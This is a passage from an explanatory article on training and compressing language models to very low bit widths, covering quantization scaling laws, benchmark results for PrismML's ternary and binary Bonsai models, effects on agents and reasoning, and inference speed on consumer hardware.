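Cost is probably the main reason no one has published a much larger model trained this way. A developer pays the full price of training and gets a model that can only be used at low precision, whereas a 16-bit model can be compressed later to any size. The savings go mainly to people who run the model, and GPUs still have no built-in support for ternary arithmetic.

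Developers also cannot be sure that the results will hold for a large model trained for a long time. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from 4-bit weights and activations grows with the number of training tokens. Its formula, for models that use low bits from the start of training, implies that this error would eventually outweigh the benefit of more data. Dremov and colleagues consider that implausible and fitted a formula in which more training always helps. Both formulas were fitted to small models. There has also been little testing of how low-bit weights interact with long reinforcement learning.

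### Four-bit training in large releases

Some of the largest open-weight releases already use quantization-aware training at four bits. Maskey and colleagues cite Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a frontier model with low-precision weights. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a version with about a trillion weights released in November 2025, Moonshot switched the experts to 4-bit weights during post-training, the final stage in which the model learns to follow instructions and reason. Reasoning models write very long answers, so decoding takes a long time and rounding errors have more steps over which to build up. Moonshot reported the model's benchmark scores for the 4-bit version.

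In August 2025, OpenAI did something similar with its gpt-oss models, whose experts take 4.25 bits per weight. Google put Gemma 3 through a short phase of low-bit training, about 5,000 steps, with the 16-bit model as the teacher.

Training at four bits is much less risky than training at one or two. In the Apple experiments, 4-bit models came close to full-precision ones trained on the same number of tokens. Rounding would erase many of the small adjustments made at the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so the low-bit phase can also take place then. Combining the two saved between 2% and 14% of the tokens in 4-bit runs.

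A trillion weights still take 500 GB at four bits each, far more memory than any laptop has. Moonshot's version mainly makes the model cheaper to run in a data centre. Anyone who wants to shrink it further has to start from weights that have already lost most of their precision.

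## More parameters or more bits for the same memory

A device with 8 GB free for weights can hold 4 billion of them at 16 bits, 16 billion at 4 bits or 64 billion at 1 bit. To work out which makes the best model, researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. The standard form, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model, is

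loss = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it is trained on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million weights, on up to 26 billion tokens. They found that training with fewer bits per weight raises the loss much as removing weights would. The formula therefore keeps its shape, with N replaced by an effective parameter count:

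N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits per weight, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to losing them. With the fitted constants, which include a small offset, a weight counts as 0.93 of a full one at 8 bits, 0.70 at 4 and 0.56 at 3. Activations and the KV cache have similar factors, and all three are multiplied together.

The paper's often-cited conclusion that 7 to 8 bits is best concerns training compute. (Maskey and colleagues give its optimum as about 6.) Kumar and colleagues assumed that weights, activations and attention all use the same number of bits, and that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens times the number of bits. At 4 bits, the model would need more than four times as many weights to make up for the lost precision.

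Someone who only needs the weights to fit in memory can leave the activations at 16 bits. In both cases, the best precision P gives the most effective parameters per bit. With the paper's constants, this is 7 bits if all three parts share a precision, but about 2.7 bits if only the weights are compressed. The 2.7-bit figure is an extrapolation, since the experiments went no lower than 3 bits. Still, the paper's results count much less against low-bit weights than its reputation suggests.

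### Do heavily trained models compress worse?

The same paper also looked at rounding after training. The added loss follows

δ = C·(D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34)·e^(−P/0.59)

Each bit removed multiplies the added loss by about five, and doubling the training tokens raises it by about 40%. Past some point, further training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues found that the effect starts to matter at about 5 bits for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight. Llama 3 8B had about 2,000 tokens per weight, which may be why 3-bit rounding damages it so much more than it damages Llama 2 7B. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern and projected that low-bit versions of models trained on 100 trillion tokens might be disappointing.

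Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the damage to the learning rate instead. They rounded the weights of hundreds of intermediate versions of open models, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding hardly changed over roughly 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, but rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate at the end of training.

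They then trained a 160-million-weight model for different lengths of time, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was similar every time. When they repeated the earlier experiments with the original gradual decay, the damage grew with the number of tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When they kept the learning rate constant and lowered it only near the end, the damage stayed flat in the 160-million-weight model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model.

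The amount of data may therefore still matter for very small models. Kumar's team had also tried a different decay schedule on its 30-million-weight model, and the damage still grew. But the projection to 100 trillion tokens looks too pessimistic. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the learning rate higher or averaging several versions of the weights, although people who download a finished model can't control either choice.

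Training with low-bit weights from the start avoids the problem, because the model needs no further rounding.

### The law in *1-Bit Wonder*

Maskey and colleagues used the same kind of formula for quantization-aware training, but studied memory directly. They compressed only the weights, using their k-means format with groups of 64, and fitted γ ≈ 3.32, α ≈ 0.63 and β ≈ 0.40. For evenly spaced values, γ is 3.71, so each weight contributes less at the same number of bits.

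For three models that take up about the same memory, the law gives:

- 4 billion weights at 16 bits: 4 × (1 − e^(−16/3.32)) = 4 × 0.992 ≈ 4.0 billion effective parameters
- 12 billion at 4.25 bits: 12 × (1 − e^(−4.25/3.32)) = 12 × 0.722 ≈ 8.7 billion
- 31 billion at 1.25 bits: 31 × (1 − e^(−1.25/3.32)) = 31 × 0.314 ≈ 9.7 billion

Moving to 4 bits more than doubles the effective parameter count, while moving from there to 1 bit adds only about 12%. At 1.25 bits per weight, 2.6 times as many weights fit in the same memory as at 4.25 bits, but each contributes less than half as much to the effective count.

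Under this law, the fewest bits are always best, partly because of the form of the equation. The number of effective parameters per bit is (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, which rises as P falls whatever the value of γ. Fitting the equation to training runs could therefore never give a best precision of, say, 3 bits for the weights alone, although the offset in Kumar's version does allow such a result. So the prediction about one bit needs a test that does not depend on the equation.

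### Three models in 7.8 GB

Maskey and colleagues ran such a test. They trained all three models on the same 150 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, then briefly on example conversations. Each model takes up about 7.8 GB.

| | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 4.0B | 8.7B | 9.7B |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
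| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Average of the 11 tests scored in per cent | 38.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on every test, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that 16 bits per weight wastes memory. The 12B model achieves 87% of the 31B model's average gain, close to the 81% that the effective parameter counts imply.

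The case for going from 4 bits to 1 is weaker. The 31B model wins nine of the twelve tests, but many of the margins are small. On HumanEval, for example, it solves only five more of the 164 problems. The 12B model is better at school maths, at following instructions and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It also matched or beat the 31B model on multiple-choice tests throughout the main training phase. Maskey and colleagues conclude that such scores are a poor guide to how well a model writes. That may be right, but they trained only one model of each kind, and the 1-bit advantage appeared only after fine-tuning.

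The "1-bit" 31B model averages 2.0 bits per weight across its whole file, and the 12B model averages 5.3. Both keep their embeddings and output layer at 16 bits, and in the 31B model these take up 3.15 GB. According to Dremov and colleagues, storing them at 4 bits with a good method loses almost no accuracy. That would free about 2.4 GB in the 31B model, enough for some 15 billion more 1-bit weights, so the comparison may understate how well 1-bit weights can perform in the same memory.

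### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kumar's and Maskey's fits nearly agree at about four bits. A 4-bit weight counts as 0.70 of a full-precision weight in Kumar's fit, and a 4.25-bit weight counts as 0.72 in Maskey's. But at 1.25 bits, a weight counts as 0.15 in Kumar's fit and 0.31 in Maskey's.

Some of that gap comes from extending Kumar's curve far below its data, and some comes from the quantizer. Kumar and colleagues used evenly spaced values with one scale for a whole channel, which may contain hundreds or thousands of weights. Maskey's smaller groups and k-means levels reduce the rounding error. With evenly spaced values, ternary weights, not binary ones, are the best choice for 8 GB in Maskey's analysis.

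The studies also used different measures. Kumar's team looked only at the loss, whereas the strongest results for one bit in *1-Bit Wonder* come from tasks in which the model writes code or open-ended answers.

Neither study tested large models trained on trillions of tokens, which is how developers train the models people use. The 31B model was trained on about five tokens per weight, while the Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 and many released models are trained on over 1,000. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, with a twentieth as many weights but 18 trillion training tokens, scored higher than the 31B model on both MMLU and GSM8K in Microsoft's tests. The testing conditions differ, but a model trained this briefly clearly has a lot of unused capacity, so 1-bit weights may handicap it less than they would a model trained for longer.

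### Can more weights always make up for fewer bits?

In an effective-parameter law, more weights can make up for fewer bits, since doubling the number of weights doubles the effective count at any precision. Several later studies cast doubt on this. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* argues that such laws relate quantization error to the model's size but not to how much text it was trained on. Its own formula includes both, along with the size of the groups of values that share a scale.

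The formula from Dremov and colleagues at Apple has a penalty that neither more weights nor more training removes:

0.43 × 2^(−1.41 × bits)

This adds 0.16 to the loss at one bit, 0.06 at two and 0.009 at four. An extra 0.16 means about 18% higher perplexity. For 8 GB of weights and equal training data, the full formula predicts that about three bits is best, two and four are nearly as good, and one is clearly worse. But this prediction extrapolates far beyond the small models in the Apple experiments.

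The Apple team also found that, for a given amount of memory, the best number of bits per weight falls as training compute grows. With little compute, a developer cannot train a large model properly, so the extra weights that fit at fewer bits are wasted.

*ParetoQ* (2025), from Meta, compared models with 1 to 4 bits per weight. Ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models did about equally well for their size and generally beat both binary and 4-bit ones. This agrees with the Apple formula, but the two results are not independent, because the Apple team used ParetoQ's quantizers. Those quantizers use one scale per row, so neither result is much evidence about binary models with one scale for every 64 weights.

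Other results on 1-bit weights are mixed. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that training a model with 1-bit instead of 4-bit weights roughly halves its size at the same loss. Maskey's law implies a smaller saving, of about a third. *pQuant* (2026) reports that adding weights alone does not improve 1-bit models enough if they set their scales by the mean absolute value. The best precision is higher when the activations also have few bits; Panferov and colleagues put it at about 4 bits, with 3 bits slightly worse.

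*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* suggests that both kinds of law are partly right. In the simplified setting it analyses, low precision shrinks the effective size of the model and the dataset, and also adds a separate error. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) found that using 4-bit arithmetic to speed up training adds a lasting error of this kind. As the compute budget grows, the other sources of loss shrink but this error remains, so the best training precision rises with the budget, whereas Kumar's law put it at the same level for every budget.

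Together, these studies give strong evidence for four bits over sixteen and fairly good evidence for two or three bits over four. Whether one bit is better depends on the quantizer, and possibly on how long the model trains.

### Reasoning models and the KV cache

All these comparisons count only the weights, not the KV cache, which becomes large when a reasoning model writes a long answer. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) includes the cache in the memory budget. It tests Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights in 1,700 combinations of size, precision, answer length and cache compression.

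4-bit weights generally made the best use of memory on difficult science questions, but not on competition mathematics. There, the 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits, and the 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits did worse than a 14-billion-weight model at 8 bits that needed less memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends more on the precision of the weights, while knowledge depends more on their number. They rounded finished models with GPTQ, so a model trained at 4 bits might do better. Still, Maskey's 1-bit model also did worse than the 4-bit one at school maths.

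The cache also upsets the match between Maskey's three models, because larger models store more for each token. At 16 bits, the layer counts and head sizes give these figures:

| Text length | 4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.8 GB | 1.6 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 3.2 GB | 6.4 GB | 8.1 GB |

The three models need nearly the same memory for a short prompt, but the 31B model would need about 5 GB more than the 4B one for a long chain of reasoning, unless its developers compressed the cache too.

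### Paying in training for memory saved later

At six operations per weight per token, training on 150 billion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations for the 4B model, 1.0 × 10²² for the 12B model and 2.8 × 10²² for the 31B model. The 31B model takes roughly eight times as much compute to train as the 4B model, although their files are the same size.

It is also a better model, so a fairer comparison is with a 16-bit model of equal quality. By Maskey's law, that model would have as many weights as the low-bit one has effective parameters:

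| Low-bit model | Its memory | Memory of an equal 16-bit model | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, 4-bit | 7.8 GB | about 17 GB | about 40% |
| 31B, 1-bit | 7.8 GB | about 20 GB | about 220% |

Using four bits per parameter cuts memory by more than half but takes 40% more training. Going from four bits to one saves little more memory and more than doubles the training required. The developer does the extra training once, while everyone who runs the model saves memory, so the trade makes most sense for a model that many people will run on small devices.

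The 31B model also does about eight times as much arithmetic per token as the 4B model, which matters most in prefill. Maskey and colleagues measured somewhat slower output for a single user as well.

A developer with enough compute to train the 31B model could instead train the 4B model on about 1.2 trillion tokens. Maskey and colleagues did not compare these two options. Their results show that low-bit weights make the best use of a fixed amount of memory when the training data is also fixed, but not that they make the best use of a fixed training budget.

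## What released low-bit models keep and lose

The scaling experiments compared models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Most accuracy figures for the compressed models that people download come from the companies that compressed them. The most detailed figures are for PrismML's Bonsai series.

The series began in early 2026 with small models. PrismML (2026) reports that the ternary Bonsai 8B scores 5 points higher on average than the binary version and needs about 600 MB more memory. An unofficial guide, *Ternary Bonsai*, gives the averages as 75.5 and 70.5.

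### Bonsai 27B and its uneven losses

In July, PrismML released compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. It ran 15 tests in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The last column below is the number of points the binary model missed divided by the number the original missed.

| Tests | Original | Ternary | Binary | Points missed, binary ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
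| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.6 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.5 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 1.6 |

PrismML describes mathematics and programming as nearly untouched, but the binary model misses 8.3 points in mathematics where the original missed 4.7, the largest proportional increase in the table. The binary model still loses far fewer points in mathematics (3.6) than in tool use (14), partly because the original model got almost all of the mathematics right. Much of the unevenness in points lost therefore comes from how hard the tests are.

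The ternary model's individual scores, which PrismML also publishes, fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, it scores 96.1, slightly above the original's 95.3. On the 2026 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the score drops from 93.3 to 87.5. The model loses 2.7 points on BFCL, which consists mostly of short function calls, but 9.3 on τ²-bench, where it must complete a whole conversation with a simulated customer.

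Conventional low-bit builds can lose abilities even more selectively. The "2-bit" build of the same Qwen model scores 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, slightly above ternary Bonsai's 88.1. But it scores only 57.5 on the 2026 AIME and 56.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles on which Bonsai scores 82.8. Someone who tested the build with a few factual questions would probably not notice anything wrong.

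### Bonsai 2 and the 98% average

Two months later, PrismML released a ternary version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B. *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports an average of 83.9 on 20 tests, against 85.4 for the original. That is 98.2% of the original's score, up from 95% for the first ternary release, and PrismML calls the result practically lossless. On these tests, Bonsai 2 follows instructions slightly better than the original. Its largest losses are about 3 points, in images and in knowledge and reasoning.

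The two percentages are not directly comparable because PrismML changed the tests. The September list leaves out MMMU-Pro and MuSR, on which the first ternary model had lost 11 and 7 points. Measurement conditions seem to have changed too, since the uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B averaged 78.5 on two instruction-following tests in the July release and 74.5 on the same tests in September. That 4-point difference is larger than the 1.5-point loss that PrismML reports for Bonsai 2.

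The September announcement also said that Bonsai 2 kept much of the original's ability in long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Of its 20 tests, however, only τ²-bench and part of BFCL involve anything of the kind. On 24 November, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* published results for both Bonsai versions on harder agent tests:

| Test | Task | Original | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
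|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE | harder software work | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line jobs | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | errands across simulated apps | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench | customer service | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench | short programs | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming puzzles | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

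In September, Bonsai 2 kept 98.2% of the original model's average score, but it keeps only 75% of the original's score on SWE-bench Verified, 55% on AppWorld and none on DeepSWE. It loses about 4 points on the benchmarks in the last two rows of the table, where the model writes a single program.

Bonsai 2.5 recovers most of this loss with the same base model and nominal size (5.9 GB), so the ternary format itself cannot have caused most of it. It is less clear what the recovery consists of. PrismML worked specifically on long sequences of tool calls, and Bonsai 2.5 beats the original on τ³-Bench, which suggests that it learned some new skills as well as regaining old ones. It still trails the original by 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench and scores slightly below Bonsai 2 on LiveCodeBench. The announcement has no new scores for general knowledge, mathematics or images.

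### Why small errors add up in long tasks

Suppose a task takes n steps, the model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, and it never recovers from one. It then completes the task with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Over 50 steps, an error rate of 0.43% per step gives a success rate of 80.6%, the original model's score on SWE-bench Verified. An error rate of 0.99% gives 60.8%, Bonsai 2's score. On a one-step test, the same error rates would give scores of 99.6% and 99.0%. An average of mostly short tests can therefore hide damage that makes the model fail another fifth of long tasks.

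Real agents can notice a failed step and try again, which makes them more robust than this formula implies. But each step's output also becomes part of the model's input at the next step, so one wrong assumption can make later mistakes more likely. The formula also can't explain a score of zero on DeepSWE. PrismML says Bonsai 2 suffered from excessive thinking and repetitive loops, and a model stuck in a loop makes no progress, however rarely it errs otherwise.

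Final scores can also hide the damage when a model recovers from its errors. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran open-weight models on τ²-bench at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, with 456 conversations per setting. The final scores showed no reliable loss at any precision. But in one case, where Google's Gemma 4 31B acted as a telephone company's support agent, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the simulated customer could use.

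The score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4% because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation and the model usually recovered in time. When Jang and colleagues counted a conversation as successful only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Outside a benchmark, an agent that emails the wrong person or deletes the wrong file may not get a second attempt.

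Compression made an existing weakness worse in these tests and created almost no new ones. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's bad calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. Qwen3.6 27B, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, hardly changed at 4 bits. Only two of the ten tested combinations of model and task showed a significant increase in errors. These results are fairly reassuring about 4-bit agents in general, but nobody has published a comparable analysis of ternary ones.

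### An outside test of Bonsai 2

Mark Bartlett, who reviews local models for the site InsiderLLM, tested Bonsai 2 on a task from his own AI agent. The model reads a message and fills in three fields: which tool the agent should use, which mode it should work in, and whether the message refers to something said earlier (its scope). Each field has four possible labels, and an answer counts only if all three are right. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, reports these results for 47 messages:

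| Correct answers out of 47 | Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | Bonsai 2, ternary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 28 | 28 |
| Mode | 24 | 27 |
| Scope | 28 | 18 |
| All three | 19 | 12 |

Bonsai 2 did worse only on scope. In 23 of its 29 scope mistakes, it chose the label for plain facts when the right label was the one for the current session or the one for everything.

This result is compatible with PrismML's 98.2%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule. Bonsai got 73 individual fields right and the 4-bit model got 80, so Bonsai kept 91% of the score when fields were counted separately, but only 63% when all three had to be right. The task is also narrow and happens to depend on a skill that Bonsai 2 had lost, and such a loss would barely lower a 20-test average. Bartlett also switched thinking off, while PrismML left it on, and a model that reasons before answering has a chance to correct its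 mistakes.

Forty-seven messages are too few to tell how large the loss is. The difference of seven could be partly chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the one-sided pattern of the scope errors. Bartlett compared Bonsai with a 4-bit build instead of the 16-bit original, and the 4-bit comparison is more useful for most of his readers.

No larger independent evaluation of Bonsai 2 or 2.5 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Press coverage does not provide one. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, for example, reports PrismML's scores for the first version and attributes them to the company. The weights are public, so any laboratory with a data-centre GPU could repeat the company's tests.

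### Long reasoning, long documents and other languages

Independent research on other compressed models is much stronger, though most of it goes no lower than three or four bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 combinations of model, compression method and precision on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, some models kept most of their ability and others lost most of it, depending on the model's size, the method and the type of task.

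Reasoning models show one way in which the damage arises. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed five of them at Meta. These are the results for the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 500 competition-style maths problems:

| Version | Correct | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
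| 3-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

The AWQ version made 265 mistakes, compared with 72 for the original. In 139 of the 265, the model had reached the right answer at some point and then abandoned it, which the original did 19 times. The increase in such cases accounts for more than 60% of the additional mistakes.

Lotfi and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the original and compressed models gave each next token. Compression changed these most where the original's predictions were already uncertain, and hardly at all for numbers and formulas. At the uncertain points, a model may write "wait", "but" or "alternatively" and begin a new line of reasoning. The compressed model did this more often and abandoned correct answers in the process.

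The team reduced the probability of 50 such tokens as the model wrote, without retraining it. This shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across the five models, usually without lowering accuracy. For the 3-bit AWQ version in the table, it prevented up to 58% of the abandoned answers and raised the score by as much as 14 points. Some of the apparent loss in ability is therefore recoverable. Larger models also lost less accuracy. A 14-billion-weight model lost only 4% of its average accuracy with the same 3-bit method.

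*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that compressed reasoning models did not write longer answers, which only partly conflicts with the results from Lotfi's team. Both studies found almost no loss with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and Lotfi's team also saw little change in answer length at that setting. The long, hesitant answers appeared under harsher compression, mostly in the smaller models.

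Even four-bit models can lose accuracy on long documents. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on tasks that required long answers. Eight-bit compression lowered accuracy by about 0.8% on average. Four-bit methods lowered it by up to 59% on long inputs, though the losses varied widely between models and methods and tended to be larger when the text was not in English.

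Both findings matter for Bonsai. PrismML advertises a context of 262,000 tokens, but its September table includes only one long-document test, AA-LCR. The table groups that test with two tests of knowledge and science in a single category, so readers cannot tell how much of the category's 2.7-point loss comes from long documents. None of the table's categories covers languages other than English, so there is almost no evidence of how well Bonsai would handle, for example, long contracts in Polish.

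### Facts are harder to keep than common sense

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, studied what a small model loses when its weights are made ternary. They converted Qwen3.5 0.8B, which has 752 million weights, using a short period of low-bit training on 72 million tokens.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the converted model first scored 23%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would give. It answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, so it may have lost the facts or only the ability to name the right letter.

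To test whether the converted model still held the facts needed to answer the questions, Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the activations in the model's last layer. It got 43.8% right with the original model's activations and 26.2% with the converted model's. The facts were therefore mostly gone, or at least no longer in a form that a simple classifier could read.

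The converted model lost less on common sense, keeping 86% to 89% of the original's score in reading comprehension, everyday physics and common-sense questions. Over ten tests on which it clearly did better than guessing, it kept 77%. These percentages overstate how much ability it kept, because guessing alone would have scored about 31% on the ten tests. The original averaged 57% and the converted model 43%, so the converted model kept less than half of the original's advantage over guessing.

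After further training to judge whether film reviews are positive, the model scored 89.8%, which is 96% of the original's score after the same training. A ternary model with little factual knowledge may therefore still be useful in an app that does one thing.

Malik and colleagues do not attribute all the damage to ternary weights, since 72 million tokens of training may have been too few to repair it. That much text probably repeats common patterns of language thousands of times but mentions most specialist facts rarely or never. PrismML's much larger Bonsai 27B loses far less, but its ternary version still gets 12% of MMLU-Redux questions wrong, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

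Microsoft's BitNet 2B4T, trained with ternary weights from the start, also seems weaker on facts. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft researchers build 1-bit AI LLM with 2B parameters* reproduces scores in which it beats Llama 3.2 1B on 14 of 16 tests. But on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering answer choices, it scores 33.6 to Llama's 37.6. Llama was trained on more than twice as much text, so the ternary weights may not be the reason.

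### What else would fit in the same memory

Most of these results compare a compressed model with its own original, which many users could not run anyway. A user with a fixed amount of memory needs to know whether a different model that fits would be better. PrismML's scores allow two comparisons that come fairly close to answering that:

| Low-bit model | Size | Alternative | Size | Average scores |
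|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.2 GB | "2-bit" Qwen3.6 27B | 9.4 GB | 80.5 against 72.7 |
| Binary Bonsai 27B | 3.9 GB | "2-bit" Qwen3.6 27B | 9.4 GB | 76.1 against 72.7 |

Bonsai wins both. The 1-bit 31B model and BitNet 2B4T also won both against 4-bit models, though by smaller margins. In all three cases, the team that built the low-bit model also ran the tests, but Bonsai's lead over the conventional 2-bit build is large enough to be convincing. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.6 27B, however, takes 17.6 GB and scores 84.99, almost the same as the original's 85.07. It is a better choice for anyone with a 24 GB graphics card, and Bartlett gives the same advice for Qwen3.8.

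PrismML prefers to compare models by what it calls intelligence density:

D = −log₂(1 − score/100) ÷ size in GB

By this measure, the binary Bonsai 27B gets 0.53 and the 4-bit build only 0.155. But dividing by size favors very small models, even poor ones. A hypothetical 0.5 GB model that scored 30% would get 1.03, almost twice Bonsai's density, but would be useless for most of these tasks.

PrismML's tables for the 27B models omit the most important comparison, which is with a smaller model that fits in the same space. They include other 27- and 31-billion-weight models but no smaller ones. A typical "4-bit" build of a 9-billion-weight model uses about five bits per weight and takes about 6 GB, less than the ternary Bonsai file. In the telecom tests by Jang and colleagues, a 4-bit Qwen3.5 9B succeeded in 95.2% of conversations and a 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B in 96.9%, a difference within the margin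 of error. For work of that kind, a user gains little by compressing a 27-billion-weight model to the size of the smaller one. Bonsai 2.5 is more likely to beat the smaller model on tasks like SWE-bench Verified, where model size probably matters more.

There is little evidence on smaller models. A hobbyist who posts as OppaAI compared the binary Bonsai 8B with Mistral's Ministral 3B as the basis for a companion chatbot. Bonsai sorted 29 of 30 requests correctly and Ministral sorted 26, but OppaAI was less happy with Bonsai's personality.

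Malik's converted model does badly by this standard. Its file is 635 MB, or more than six bits per weight, because the embeddings are still stored at 16 bits and take up about 500 MB. A build of the original model at about five bits per weight would be about 490 MB and probably retain far more of the original's knowledge.

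## Speed and energy on real hardware

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to use. In each decoding step the processor reads all the active weights once, which puts a ceiling on the speed for a single user:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For an ordinary model, the bytes read per token are roughly the size of the file.

### The bandwidth ceiling

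PrismML's binary Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, can read 1,792 GB per second from memory, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. Apple (2026) lists up to 614 GB per second for the M5 Max, its fastest laptop chip of that generation, but also sells a version that reads 460 GB per second. PrismML does not specify which version of the M5 Max it tested.

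| Chip | Ceiling for 3.9 GB | PrismML's best speed | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 459 tokens/s | 163 tokens/s | 35% |
| M5 Max, 614 GB/s | 157 tokens/s | 87 tokens/s | 55% |
| M5 Max, 460 GB/s | 118 tokens/s | 87 tokens/s | 74% |

On the RTX 5090, reading the weights should take 2.2 milliseconds per token, but generating each token takes 6.1. Much of the difference probably comes from fixed delays. The software sends the GPU hundreds of small jobs per token, and each job takes time to start, however small the weights are. PrismML attributes its results on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, to these delays. The ternary model runs at 98 tokens per second on the H100 and the binary model at 105, although the binary file is about half the size. On a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro, which has much slower memory, switching from the ternary model to the binary one raises the speed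 from 26 to 44 tokens per second.

Unpacking the one-bit weights also takes time. In *Running 1-bit Bonsai 27B LLM* (vipul.xyz, 2026), a hobbyist timed the binary model on two rented Nvidia cards with nearly the same memory bandwidth, about 300 GB per second. The newer L4 produced 34.6 tokens per second and the older T4 produced 18.3, so memory bandwidth cannot have been what limited the T4.

Speed also depends on the software. On the hobbyist's MacBook with the basic M5 chip, the model ran at 18.8 tokens per second in llama.cpp and 24.4 in a modified version of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. PrismML reports 66 tokens per second for llama.cpp on the M5 Max, so its figure of 87 probably comes from MLX as well.

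These speeds matter most for reasoning models, which write a lot before they answer. The small 16-bit model that Lotfi and colleagues tested wrote about 5,200 tokens per competition-style maths problem. Bonsai would need this long to write as much:

| Device | Tokens per second | Time for 5,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 163 | 32 seconds |
| H100 | 105 | 50 seconds |
| Laptop with M5 Max | 87 | 1 minute |
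| MacBook with basic M5 | 24 | 3½ minutes |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11 | 8 minutes |
| Old laptop with a 4 GB gaming GPU | 4.2 | 21 minutes |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1.1 | 79 minutes |

The MacBook, old laptop and Raspberry Pi figures come from the hobbyist, and the others come from PrismML. People read at roughly 5 to 7 tokens per second, so the iPhone is fast enough for ordinary chat but slow for hard problems.

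### The larger of two times

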